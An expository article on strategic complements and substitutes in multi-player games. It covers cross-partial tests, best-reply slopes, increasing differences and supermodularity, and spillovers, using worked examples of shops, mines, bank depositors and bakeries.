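# Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes in Multi-Player Games

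## Games, marginal returns and best replies

Actions are strategic complements when an increase in one player's action raises the other players' gain from increasing theirs, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that gain. The players can be firms, governments, bank depositors or anyone else whose best choice depends on what others choose.

If one of two shoe shops on the same street raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other shop, which then sells more pairs at any given price. Raising its own price by a pound now brings the second shop an extra pound on more pairs than before, while driving away about as many customers. Raising the price has become more attractive, so the two prices are strategic complements. If one of two mines selling the same ore digs more, the market price falls, and an extra tonne from the other mine earns less than before. Digging more has become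 less attractive, so the two outputs are strategic substitutes.

Both patterns also occur outside shops and mines. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) list many examples of complements. When more depositors pull their money out of a shaky bank, the rest have more reason to withdraw, and when more people join a communication system, the gain from joining often rises. They also describe a model of oil exploration in which drilling decisions are substitutes. A firm that drills early gives its neighbour free information about what lies underground, so the neighbour does better to wait.

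### The vocabulary, on two small examples

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff function for each, which turns everyone's actions into a number that the player wants to make as large as possible. Player i's action is usually written x_i, the list of everyone else's actions x_-i, and player i's payoff u_i(x_i, x_-i). The actions must be ordered, so that "more" has a meaning. Prices and tonnes are already ordered. If a depositor can only leave her money in the bank or withdraw it, calling withdrawal the higher action is enough to order the two.

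Suppose that two mines dig ore at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their combined output. Mine 1's payoff is then u_1 = x_1(12 − x_1 − x_2). If it digs 3 units and mine 2 digs 4, the price is 5 and mine 1 earns 15. With a third mine, x_-1 would be the pair (x_2, x_3), and the price would be 12 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3.

A player's marginal return is the rate at which its payoff changes as its own action increases and the other players' actions stay fixed. If mine 1 raises its action from 3 to 3.1 while mine 2 stays at 4, mine 1's payoff rises from 15 to 15.19. The gain is 0.19 for a tenth of a unit, or 1.9 per unit, and this rate approaches 2 as the step shrinks. The limit is called a partial derivative and is written ∂u_1/∂x_1. For mine 1 it equals 12 − 2x_1 − x_2.

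A second derivative is the rate at which a first derivative changes. Mine 1's marginal return falls by 2 for each extra unit that mine 1 digs and by 1 for each extra unit that mine 2 digs. These rates, −2 and −1, are both second derivatives of mine 1's payoff. The outputs are strategic substitutes because the effect of the other mine's digging, −1, is negative.

The −2 means that mine 1's payoff is concave in its own output. A smooth payoff is concave in a player's own action when the marginal return never rises as that action increases, so the second derivative with respect to that action is zero or negative. With mine 2 at 4, outputs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 earn mine 1 a payoff of 12, 15, 16, 15 and 12. The successive changes are +3, +1, −1 and −3, each 2 less than the one before. Concavity guarantees that a point where the marginal return is zero is a maximum. Without concavity, such a point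 can be a minimum. For example, the payoff (x − 4)² has a marginal return of zero at x = 4, where the payoff is lowest.

A player's best reply is the action that maximises its payoff given what the others do, or the set of such actions if several tie. The mine's payoff is concave, so setting its marginal return to zero gives its best reply, x_1 = 6 − x_2/2. Against an output of 4 the best reply is 4, and against an output of 6 it is 3.

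We can analyse the shops the same way. Now x_1 and x_2 are prices, and shop 1 sells 12 − 2x_1 + x_2 pairs of shoes, which again cost nothing to supply.

| | Two shops choosing prices | Two mines choosing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of player 1 | x_1(12 − 2x_1 + x_2) | x_1(12 − x_1 − x_2) |
| Marginal return | 12 − 4x_1 + x_2 | 12 − 2x_1 − x_2 |
| Change in marginal return per unit of own action | −4 | −2 |
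| Change in marginal return per unit of the rival's action | +1 | −1 |
| Best reply | 3 + x_2/4 | 6 − x_2/2 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

The last row uses the solution concept that John Nash introduced in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Such an equilibrium need not be good for the players. Two mines that each dug 3 would earn 18 apiece, compared with 16 in equilibrium. But either mine could then earn 20.25 by raising its output to 4.5, so the arrangement would not hold without some way of enforcing it.

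In both examples each player settles on one definite action, which makes the equilibrium pure. In a mixed equilibrium at least one player chooses at random, with fixed probabilities. In the standard example, two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins a pound from the second if the sides match and loses a pound if they differ. Whatever sides they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so no pure equilibrium exists. The mixed equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, because neither can then improve on an average payoff of zero. More generally, a game with finitely many actions always has a mixed equilibrium but may not have a pure one. Takeshita and Kawasaki (2012) start from this fact in *Necessity and Sufficiency for the Existence of a Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*.

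The sign in the fourth row of the table determines whether players' reactions to each other reinforce or offset a change in conditions. Suppose demand grows in both markets, so that 12 becomes 15. A shop that expected its rival to stay at 4 would raise its price by 0.75, to 4.75. But the rival raises its price too, which makes a still higher price worthwhile, and both end up at 5, an increase of 1. A mine that expected its rival to stay at 4 would expand by 1.5, to 5.5. But the rival expands too, which makes expanding less worthwhile, and both end up at 5, also an increase of 1. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, describes the first case as a multiplier, meaning that at a stable equilibrium with complementarities, the full response to a change in conditions exceeds the direct response of a player who takes the others' behaviour as given.

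### Where the distinction came from

The idea of complementarity is older than game theory and was first applied to one person choosing several things. Vives traces it to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and to the notion that the marginal value of one action rises with the level of the same agent's other actions. Coffee and sugar, the textbook pair, are complements in this sense if an extra spoonful of sugar is worth more to somebody who has more coffee. Lenfant, however, in *The Discreet Charm of Substitutability*, attributes the first formal definition of "competing" and "completing" goods to Rudolf Auspitz and Richard Lieben, who published a treatise on the theory of price in 1889.

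Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, objected to applying the definition to consumers because it requires utility to be a definite quantity, whereas a person's conduct can reveal only a ranking of bundles. Suppose somebody ranks combinations of x cups of coffee and y spoons of sugar by the product xy. On that scale, more sugar raises the marginal utility of coffee. The scale −1/(xy) ranks all combinations of positive amounts in the same order, but on this scale more sugar lowers the marginal utility of coffee. The definition therefore classifies the two goods as complements or competitors for the same person with the same tastes, depending on an arbitrary choice of utility scale.

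Some seventy years later, Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, proved a precise version of this complaint. For any consumer who always prefers more to less and chooses among finitely many bundles, there is a utility function that represents the consumer's preferences and makes all the goods complements in Edgeworth's sense. No record of a rational consumer's purchases could therefore contradict the assumption that the goods are complements in this sense.

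The objection has less force in a game. Another player chooses the other action, so it can change independently, and one can ask which way a player's best reply moves in response. That direction does not depend on the payoff scale because, as Vives notes, an increasing transformation of a payoff leaves the best reply unchanged. A firm that would raise its price in response to a rival's price rise would do so whether its owners maximized profits or the logarithm of profits.

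The operations researcher Donald Topkis extended the analysis from one decision-maker to several. His 1978 paper dealt with maximising functions whose arguments reinforce one another, and his 1979 paper with games in which each player's payoff has this property. According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis showed in the second paper that best replies in such games rise or stay the same as the other players' actions rise, and used this to prove that pure equilibria exist. The method relies on the ordering of actions and needs no concavity or derivatives, so it applies to a depositor's two options as well as to a price that varies smoothly.

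The names came separately, from the study of industries with few firms. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) introduced "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985. They studied firms whose conduct in one market changes their costs in another, and so changes their rivals' behaviour there. To work out whether such a firm gains or loses, they asked how aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, affects its competitors' marginal profits. Earlier studies of how established firms deter newcomers had looked at the newcomers' total profits.

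In the two examples, an aggressive move from equilibrium does the same damage to the other player but draws opposite responses. When one shop cuts its price from 4 to 2, the other shop's profit drops from 32 to 24. When one mine raises its output from 4 to 6, the other mine's profit drops from 16 to 8. Each injured player loses 8, so we have to predict its response from its marginal return rather than from its loss. The injured shop now gains by charging less, and its best reply is to cut its own price to 3.5. The injured mine gains by digging less, and its best reply is to reduce its output to 3. A firm considering aggression should therefore expect retaliation in the first market and accommodation in the second.

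Earlier studies focused on total profits and invariably emphasised the use of excess capacity to keep entrants out. But Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed that under strategic complements an established firm has a reason to invest too little in fixed costs. Investment that lowers its production costs also makes the firm compete more aggressively. Its rivals then compete more aggressively in response, so the firm may earn more without the investment.

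Economists soon combined Topkis's mathematics with the new terms. Vives applied the theory of ordered games to oligopoly from 1985 onwards, and Milgrom and Roberts extended it to a wide range of economic models in 1990. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, report that economists in every field now use these methods. Usage still differs slightly. Milgrom and Roberts use "strategic complements" for games in which best replies slope upwards, whereas Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer distinguished complements from substitutes by how a rival's move affects marginal profit. The two descriptions agree for the shops and the mines because each payoff is concave in the player's own action. When a rival's move raises the marginal return at the old best reply, the player has to increase the action to bring the marginal return back to zero.

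## The definitions and the cross-partial test

For the shops and the mines, the classification depended on a single number, the effect of the rival's action on a player's marginal return, which was +1 in one case and −1 in the other. With more players there are more of these numbers, and for most payoffs they vary with all players' current actions.

Suppose that n players each choose one number and that their payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, meaning that the second derivatives exist and vary without jumps. The cross-partial of player i with player j, ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j, is the rate at which i's marginal return changes as x_j rises. The actions are strategic complements if

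∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j ≥ 0

for every player i, every other player j and every combination of actions. They are strategic substitutes if the same holds with ≤ in place of ≥.

Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) define complements this way in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*. In *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, Yu (2024) links the same inequality, for two firms, to the original 1985 wording about aggressive play and rivals' marginal profits. A more aggressive price is a lower one, so that wording in effect reverses the sign of both firms' prices. The two reversals cancel, leaving the cross-partial unchanged.

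Each player has n − 1 others to respond to, so there are n(n − 1) signs to check: 2 for two players, 6 for three and 90 for ten. Each pair needs two checks because player i's cross-partial with j comes from u_i, while player j's with i comes from u_j, and the two can differ even in sign. The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, but this only makes cross-partials of the same payoff equal.

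Suppose a burglar chooses how many nights to work, x_1, and a police force that values arrests chooses how many patrols to send out, x_2. Their payoffs are x_1(4 − x_2) − x_1²/2 and x_1x_2 − x_2²/2. The burglar's cross-partial is −1 because more patrols make an extra night's burglary less attractive, and the police force's is +1 because more burglary makes an extra patrol more worthwhile. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) calls this pattern "opposing differences", and it makes a game mixed even with two players. One of the two effects can also be zero. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) studies networks in which two players are linked if either one's action affects the other's incentives, so a corner shop that watches a supermarket's prices is linked to it even if the supermarket ignores the shop.

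With three or more players, a payoff also has mixed derivatives that do not matter. Player 1's payoff can contain a term such as −5x_2x_3, perhaps because heavy digging by mines 2 and 3 together floods mine 1's access road. The flooding costs mine 1 the same amount however much it digs, so it does not affect mine 1's marginal return. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, call two payoff functions strategically equivalent if they rank a player's own actions identically against every combination of the others' actions. Adding any function of the others' actions alone to a payoff produces one that is strategically equivalent to the original.

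### Weak and strict, global and local

The definitions above are weak because they allow cross-partials of zero. A game in which no player affects any other therefore belongs to both classes. This is harmless and often convenient, since most pairs of players in a large network do not interact. The strict version, which *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* adopts for two players, requires every cross-partial to be positive for complements or negative for substitutes. The difference matters when a player has several best replies to the same actions by the others, as explained below.

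The definitions are also global, because they cover every combination of actions. A cross-partial can have one sign at an equilibrium and the other elsewhere. Suppose two colleagues work on a joint project. A little effort from one makes the other more productive, but beyond a certain point they get in each other's way. Colleague 1's payoff is x_1(1 + x_2 − x_2²) − x_1²/2, and colleague 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. Colleague 1's marginal return is then 1 + x_2 − x_2² − x_1, and the cross-partial is 1 − 2x_2, which is positive when colleague 2 puts in less than half a unit of effort and negative when colleague 2 puts in more.

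In this game's only equilibrium, both colleagues work one unit, and the cross-partial there is −1. If colleague 2 reduces effort from 1 to 0.9, colleague 1's best reply rises from 1 to 1.09. But if colleague 2 reduces effort from 0.3 to 0.2, colleague 1's best reply falls from 1.21 to 1.16. The efforts are therefore substitutes near the equilibrium, but the game as a whole belongs to neither class. The local sign is enough to predict how each colleague responds to a small disturbance of the equilibrium, but not to draw conclusions about the whole set of equilibria or about play that starts far from one. In many contests, the sign of the cross-partial similarly depends on who is ahead.

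### The slope of the best reply

If payoffs are smooth and well behaved, the cross-partial also determines how far a best reply moves. Let R_i be player i's best reply to the others' actions, and write u_ii for ∂²u_i/∂x_i² and u_ij for ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j. If R_i lies strictly inside the range of possible actions, the marginal return there is zero:

∂u_i/∂x_i (R_i, x_-i) = 0.

This equation continues to hold as x_j changes, because R_i adjusts to keep it true. A change in x_j affects the left-hand side directly, at the rate u_ij, and also through the adjustment of R_i, at the rate u_ii times ∂R_i/∂x_j. The two effects must cancel, so

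u_ij + u_ii · ∂R_i/∂x_j = 0, and therefore ∂R_i/∂x_j = −u_ij/u_ii.

The numerator measures how far j's move pushes i's marginal return away from zero, and the denominator measures how quickly i's own action brings it back. The formula gives −1/(−4) = 1/4 for the shops and −(−1)/(−2) = −1/2 for the mines, the same best-reply slopes found earlier.

If u_ii is negative, the slope of the best reply has the same sign as the cross-partial. *Moral Geometry* (2026) can therefore define strategic complements and substitutes by that slope in the two-player case. It assumes that each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action and that the best reply is unique and lies inside the relevant range.

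The derivation fails if the best reply is at a limit. Suppose mine 1's shaft can lift no more than 3 units. Without the limit, the mine would dig 6 − x_2/2, which is more than 3 whenever mine 2 digs less than 6. In that range mine 1 digs 3 and does not respond to small changes in x_2, although the cross-partial is still −1 and the formula still gives a slope of −1/2.

The formula holds without concavity, as long as u_ii is negative at the best reply. Root and Sadler give an example whose two-player version is u_1 = (b − x_1 + g·x_2)e^(x_1), where b and g are constants. The marginal return is (b − 1 + g·x_2 − x_1)e^(x_1), so the best reply is b − 1 + g·x_2. When x_1 is more than one unit below the best reply, u_11 is positive, so the payoff is not concave. At the best reply, u_11 equals −e^(x_1) and the cross-partial equals g·e^(x_1), so the formula correctly gives a slope of g. The payoff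 has a single peak because the marginal return is positive below the best reply and negative above it. Bervoets and colleagues assume a single peak instead of concavity, which is enough to make the best reply unique.

### Increasing differences

We can show that best replies rise under strategic complements without using the slope formula at all. Instead of a small increase in player i's action, consider a move from any action x_i to any higher action x_i′. The gain from this move is the sum of the marginal returns along the way:

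u_i(x_i′, x_-i) − u_i(x_i, x_-i) = ∫ ∂u_i/∂x_i (s, x_-i) ds, for s from x_i to x_i′.

Now let player j move from x_j up to x_j′ while everyone else stays put. The gain changes by

∫∫ ∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j ds dt, for s from x_i to x_i′ and t from x_j to x_j′.

If the cross-partial is never negative, neither is this double integral. Moving to a higher action is therefore at least as attractive when another player's action is higher, a property called increasing differences. The same holds when several other players raise their actions, because we can raise them one at a time and add up the changes. The argument doesn't use the second derivative u_ii, and it holds whether a best reply is in the interior or at a limit of the action range.

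With increasing differences, a player's best reply never falls when the other player's action rises, except when the player is choosing between tied actions. Suppose that 5 is a best reply when the other player's action is low, and 3 is a best reply when it is high. Against the low action, moving from 3 to 5 does not lower the player's payoff, because 5 is a best reply there. Increasing differences make the move at least as attractive against the high action, so 5 must be a best reply there too. The same reasoning in reverse shows that 3 is also a best reply against the low action. The player is therefore indifferent between 3 and 5 in both cases, and the fall from 5 to 3 comes only from breaking the tie differently.

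The largest and smallest best replies therefore never fall as the others' actions rise. If the cross-partials are strictly positive, a player gains strictly more from moving up against the high action than against the low one, so a tie of this kind cannot persist. Vives and Vravosinos note that no selection of best replies can then fall. A best reply can still stay the same, as it did for the mine with the small shaft.

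The argument is a special case of Topkis's monotonicity theorem. If a payoff has increasing differences between the maximiser's choice and an outside parameter, the set of best choices rises with the parameter, in the sense just described. For player i, the parameter is the other players' actions. Yildiz (2024) also applies the theorem in the lecture *Supermodular Games* to a monopolist with unit cost c, whose profit from charging p is (p − c)D(p), where D(p) is the quantity demanded. The cross-partial of profit between p and c is −D′(p), which is positive because demand falls as the price rises. The monopolist will therefore never lower its price when its unit cost rises, whatever the curvature of demand.

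For strategic substitutes, we can reverse the ordering on the other players' actions. The same argument then shows that a player's largest and smallest best replies never rise as the others' actions rise.

A second theorem by Topkis shows that the sign test is exact. A function f of several numbers is supermodular if, for any two points x and y, f(x) + f(y) is no greater than the sum of its values at two other points, one taking the larger of each pair of coordinates and the other taking the smaller. For a function of two numbers, this condition compares the values at the four corners of a rectangle. The value where both numbers are high plus the value where both are low must be at least the sum of the other two values, which is equivalent to increasing differences.

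By Topkis's characterisation theorem, as Milgrom and Roberts give it, a twice continuously differentiable function on a box is supermodular if and only if every cross-partial between two different variables is nonnegative. The theorem does not restrict the second derivative with respect to any single variable. The double integral above proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, if a cross-partial is negative at some point, then by continuity it is also negative on a small rectangle nearby, and the comparison of corners fails there.

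### A best reply that jumps

The slope formula can even get the direction wrong. Suppose two offices each decide what share of their staff, between 0 and 1, to move to a new messaging system. Office 1's payoff is

u_1 = x_1² + x_1(x_2 − 1.5).

The first term is the benefit of having colleagues in the same office on the system, x_1x_2 is the benefit of reaching people in the other office, and 1.5x_1 is the cost of moving. The marginal return to x_1 is 2x_1 + x_2 − 1.5. It rises by 1 for each unit of x_2, so the cross-partial is +1 everywhere, and office 1 should move more staff when office 2 does.

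The best reply does rise with x_2, but in a single jump. The second derivative of the office's payoff in its own action is +2, so the payoff is convex and its maximum lies at one end of the range. Moving nobody earns 0, and moving everybody earns x_2 − 0.5. So the best reply is 0 when x_2 is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both are best replies.

Setting the marginal return to zero gives x_1 = 0.75 − x_2/2, which is office 1's worst choice. If x_2 is 0.5, for example, it means moving half the staff, which earns −0.25, while moving none or all of them earns 0. The slope formula correctly shows that this minimum falls as x_2 rises, but anyone who mistook the minimum for the best response would conclude that office 1 moves fewer staff when office 2 moves more. The increasing-differences argument gives the right answer because it compares whole moves from one action to another.

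### Payoff tables and kinked payoffs

Derivatives do not exist if a player has only a few separate actions, but increasing differences still make sense. Suppose that player i chooses between a low action a and a high action b, and so does player j. Write G(x_j) for player i's gain from choosing the high action instead of the low one when player j chooses x_j. The test that Neary uses is the sign of

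G(b) − G(a),

the gain when the other player's action is high minus the gain when it is low. The difference is at least zero for complements and at most zero for substitutes.

In one example, two depositors have money in a shaky bank. If both leave it in, each gets 12. If either withdraws, the bank has to sell its assets early and raises only 14. A depositor who withdraws alone gets 10 and leaves 4 for the other. If both withdraw, each gets 7. Withdrawing is the higher action.

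| Payoff of depositor 1 | Depositor 2 stays | Depositor 2 withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12 | 4 |
| Withdraw | 10 | 7 |
| Gain from withdrawing | −2 | +3 |

The gain from withdrawing rises by 5 if the other depositor also withdraws, so withdrawals are strategic complements. Depositor 2 faces the same table, so the second sign is also positive.

When each player has more than two actions, it is enough to test neighbouring actions. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) defines a supermodular two-player game this way, requiring a strict inequality for each block of two adjacent rows and two adjacent columns. The difference across any larger rectangle is the sum of the differences across the blocks inside it. A table with five actions for each player therefore needs only 16 checks, one for each adjacent block, instead of 100 for all the rectangles. If the mines can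 dig only whole units, every block gives −1. For example, raising its output from 2 units to 3 earns mine 1 an extra 4 when mine 2 digs 3 units, and an extra 3 when mine 2 digs 4.

With more than two players, the inequality must hold for every combination of the remaining players' actions. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and each member gains 1 if a proposal passes. Voting yes helps member 1 only when the other two are split. If member 3 votes no, a switch by member 2 from no to yes raises member 1's gain from voting yes from 0 to 1. If member 3 votes yes, the same switch lowers it from 1 to 0. The votes are therefore neither complements nor substitutes, although they would look like complements if we checked only the case where member 3 votes no.

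The derivative-free test also works for payoffs with kinks. Suppose two people's joint output equals the smaller of their efforts, and each receives the full output and bears a cost of half a unit per unit of their own effort. Player 1's payoff, min(x_1, x_2) − x_1/2, has a kink where the efforts are equal. Raising x_1 from 1 to 2 lowers this payoff by 0.5 when x_2 = 1 but raises it by 0.5 when x_2 = 2. More generally, extra effort adds to output only up to the other player's level, so the gain from any increase never shrinks as that level rises, which makes the efforts strategic complements.

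### Players who choose several things

A firm may choose both a price and an advertising budget, and a government may choose the size of several branches of its armed forces. The conditions on pairs of players are then not enough, because a player's own choices also affect each other.

Suppose a firm chooses an amount of research p and an amount of advertising q, which compete for the attention of the same managers. A rival does an amount of research t, and the firm's payoff is

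5p + 10q + 5pt + qt − pq/2 − p²/2 − q²/2.

Each unit of the rival's research raises the marginal return to the firm's research by 5 and the marginal return to its advertising by 1. Within the firm, each unit of either activity lowers the marginal return to the other by half a unit. Setting both marginal returns to zero gives p = 6t for research and q = 10 − 2t for advertising, where t is the rival's research. Advertising falls as t rises because the firm's additional research lowers the marginal return to advertising by more than the rival's research raises it.

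To exclude such cases, the cross-partials between a player's own choices must also be at least zero. Milgrom and Roberts collect the full set of conditions for what they call a smooth supermodular game:

- There are finitely many players, and each of their choices ranges over a bounded interval that includes its end points.
- Payoffs are twice continuously differentiable.
- For each player, the cross-partial between any two of the player's own choices is at least zero.
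- For each player, the cross-partial between any of the player's own choices and any choice of another player is at least zero.

Two firms that each set two variables have 2 cross-partials of the first kind and 8 of the second. If each player sets only one variable, the third condition holds automatically and the fourth is the definition of strategic complements.

The bounded interval matters because a best reply need not exist without it. If player 1's payoff is x_1x_2 and x_1 has no upper limit, player 1 can always gain by raising x_1 when x_2 is positive. For two-player games of strategic substitutes, Vives and Vravosinos reverse the sign of the fourth condition but keep the third, because a player's own choices must still reinforce each other if they are all to move in the same direction.

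### The linear game

One family of payoffs is simple enough to solve by hand and can represent either class. Each of n players chooses a number x_i and receives

u_i = a·x_i − x_i²/2 + ρ·x_i·Σ_{j≠i} x_j,

where a is a positive constant, the sum runs over all the other players, and ρ, the Greek letter rho, measures how strongly they affect player i's incentives.

With three players, player 1's marginal return is a − x_1 + ρ(x_2 + x_3). Its derivative with respect to either x_2 or x_3 is ρ. The same is true for players 2 and 3, so all six cross-partials equal ρ at every combination of actions. The actions are therefore strategic complements if ρ is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. The second derivative in a player's own action is −1, so setting the marginal return to zero gives player 1's best reply, a + ρ(x_2 + x_3). With any number of players, player i's best reply is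 a + ρ·Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

The shops and the mines are both cases of this linear game. Dividing a payoff by a positive constant leaves the best reply unchanged. Dividing the shop's payoff by 4 gives a = 3 and ρ = 1/4, and dividing the mine's payoff by 2 gives a = 6 and ρ = −1/2. If all n players choose the same action in equilibrium, that action is a/(1 − (n − 1)ρ), which is 4 for both the two shops and the two mines, as before. If a third mine opens, each mine digs 3 units and the price falls from 4 to 3.

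Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2023), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, use the same best reply with a constant that can vary between players, and restrict ρ to values between −1 and 1/(n − 1), where the game has exactly one equilibrium. For three players the upper limit is 1/2. At that value, a player would respond to a one-unit increase by both others with a one-unit increase, and a common action x would have to satisfy x = a + x, which is impossible. At the lower limit of −1, each player's best reply equals a minus the sum of the others' actions. If a is the same for everyone, any actions that add up to a form an equilibrium.

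The effects can differ between pairs of players. In the version that Root and Sadler study, each ordered pair has its own weight g_ij, which replaces ρ and equals the cross-partial of i with j. Suppose a firm that makes shoe polish joins the two shoe shops. Shoes and polish are used together, so a higher price for one reduces demand for the other. Each shoe shop now sells 12 minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price, minus the price of polish. The polish maker sells 12 minus twice its own price, minus both shops' prices. Each row below shows how one firm's marginal return changes when each of the three prices rises by one unit.

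| | Price of shop 1 | Price of shop 2 | Price of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| Shop 2 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| Polish maker | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The diagonal entries are second derivatives in a firm's own price and do not affect the classification. Of the six off-diagonal entries, two are positive and four are negative, so this is a mixed game. Dividing each payoff by 4 turns these six entries into the weights g_ij, which are 1/4 or −1/4.

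The linear game's cross-partials are constants, so it cannot represent a game like that of the two colleagues, in which the cross-partial's sign depends on how much each is already doing. Its payoffs are also symmetric around the best reply, which a linear best reply does not require. In the linear game, a player whose best reply is 5 loses equally by choosing 4 or 6. With Root and Sadler's exponential payoff, which also has a linear best reply, the same player would earn about 148 at 5, about 109 at 4 and nothing at 6. A researcher who observed only best replies could not tell the two payoffs apart.

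### Applying the test

1. List the players and their actions, and decide for each action which direction counts as more. Note the range over which each action can vary.
2. Write down each player's payoff and drop any term that does not contain the player's own action.
3. For smooth payoffs, differentiate each payoff with respect to the player's own action, and then differentiate the result with respect to each other player's action. With one action per player this gives n(n − 1) expressions. For separate actions or kinked payoffs, compare the gain from moving up at a lower and a higher action of each other player, for every combination of the remaining players' actions.
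4. Find the sign of each expression over the whole range of actions. If none is ever negative, the actions are strategic complements, and if none is ever positive, they are strategic substitutes. If some are positive and others negative, the game is mixed. If one expression changes sign, work out where it does so and restrict any conclusion to the region in question. Best replies may still rise or fall consistently when this test fails, because weaker conditions, such as single crossing or the same test on the logarithm of the payoff, can be enough.
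5. If any player chooses several things, check that the cross-partials between that player's own choices are at least zero.
6. To find the size of a response as well as its direction, locate the best reply, confirm that it is in the interior and that u_ii is negative there, and compute −u_ij/u_ii.

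## What the classification is not, and what it depends on

The term "strategic complements" can suggest goods that people use together, or players who help one another. It refers to neither.

Two goods are complementary if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with shoes and polish. This describes buyers' demand, whereas strategic complementarity is a relation between the choices of the players, who in these examples are the sellers. The two shoe shops' prices are strategic complements even though their goods compete, while the prices of a shoe shop and the polish maker are strategic substitutes even though their goods are complementary.

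With linear demand like this, the pattern reverses when sellers choose quantities. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, treat goods as complementary if extra output of one does not lower the price of the other. Suppose smelters mix mine 2's ore with mine 1's, so mine 1's price is 12 − x_1 + x_2/2. The cross-partial of mine 1's profit is now +1/2 instead of −1, so the two outputs are strategic complements. This pattern can fail with other demand curves. According to *Multimarket Oligopoly*, quantity competition with constant-elasticity demand can also produce strategic complements.

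### Spillovers

A spillover is the effect of one player's action on the level of another's payoff, ∂u_i/∂x_j. Calciano notes in *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization* (2011) that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer called an effect on total profit "conventional" to distinguish it from a "strategic" effect on marginal profit. A spillover of either sign can occur with a cross-partial of either sign. Each cell of the table gives player 1's payoff in a game where player 2's payoff has the same form and both actions are positive.

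| | Strategic complements (cross-partial positive) | Strategic substitutes (cross-partial negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive spillover | Search for trading partners: x_1x_2 − x_1³/3 | Shared flood wall: ln(1 + x_1 + x_2) − x_1/4 |
| Negative spillover | Arms race: −e^(x_2 − x_1) − x_1²/2 | Two mines: x_1(12 − x_1 − x_2) |

The games in the left column are simple versions of two that Milgrom and Roberts analyse. Two traders are more likely to meet if either searches harder, so one trader's effort benefits the other and also makes the other's effort more productive. In the arms race, a country's security depends on its lead over its rival, and each addition to the lead is worth less than the one before. A rival's new weapon therefore harms the country but also makes the country's next weapon more valuable. In the flood wall game, a neighbour's bricks help but make one's own bricks less necessary.

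The cross-partial determines how players respond to each other, and the spillover determines whether they would gain by moving together. At an equilibrium in the interior of the action range, each player's own marginal return is zero, so if everyone raises their action slightly, the change in a player's payoff comes almost entirely from the spillovers. The traders and the neighbours would therefore gain from jointly doing a little more than in equilibrium, while the armed countries and the mines would gain from jointly doing a little less.

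Adding a function of the other players' actions alone to a player's payoff, like the cost of the flooded access road, can change the spillover but not the cross-partial. In the search game the marginal return is x_2 − x_1², and the pure equilibria are for both traders to make no effort or for both to make one unit. Each earns 0 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Now suppose that each trader's searching also disturbs the other, at a cost of 2 per unit, so that player 1's payoff becomes

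x_1x_2 − x_1³/3 − 2x_2.

The marginal return, the cross-partial and the equilibria are unchanged. But the spillover has changed from x_1 to x_1 − 2, which is negative for any effort below 2. Each trader now earns −4/3 in the active equilibrium, so both prefer the idle one. An observer who saw only how the traders respond to each other could not tell which equilibrium they prefer.

The two concepts have one link. Because the order of differentiation does not matter, the cross-partial is also the rate at which the spillover on a player changes as that player's own action rises. Under strategic complements, a spillover that is nonnegative at a player's lowest action is therefore nonnegative at every higher action. This lets Milgrom and Roberts compare welfare by checking the spillovers on a player only at that player's lowest action. If they are nonnegative there, the player does at least as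 well in the higher of two equilibria as in the lower.

### The payoff scale

The sign of the cross-partial can depend on the scale on which we measure payoffs. Suppose two bakeries each make loaves at a unit cost of c, and bakery i sells p_i^(−ε)·p_j^γ loaves, where ε is greater than 1 and γ is positive. Its profit is

(p_i − c)·p_i^(−ε)·p_j^γ,

and its marginal return is

p_j^γ · p_i^(−ε−1) · [εc − (ε − 1)p_i].

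The marginal return is zero at p_i = εc/(ε − 1), which is the best reply whatever the rival charges. The cross-partial is the same square bracket multiplied by positive terms, so it is positive when the bakery's price is below its best reply and negative when it is above. By the test on profits, the prices are therefore neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes, although neither bakery ever responds to the other.

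With c = 1, ε = 2, γ = 1 and sales multiplied by 100, the best reply is 2. If the rival charges 2, prices of 1.25, 2 and 4 earn a bakery 32, 50 and 37.5. If the rival charges 4, the same prices earn 64, 100 and 75. The rival's higher price doubles both the gain from moving up to the best price and the loss from going beyond it, but both stay the same in proportion to profit.

Taking logarithms turns equal proportions into equal differences. The logarithm of the bakery's profit is

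ln(p_i − c) − ε·ln p_i + γ·ln p_j.

No term contains both prices, so the cross-partial is zero everywhere, in agreement with the constant best reply.

More generally, suppose we replace a payoff u_i by g(u_i), where g is smooth and increasing. Differentiating twice gives

new cross-partial = g′ × old cross-partial + g″ × marginal return × spillover.

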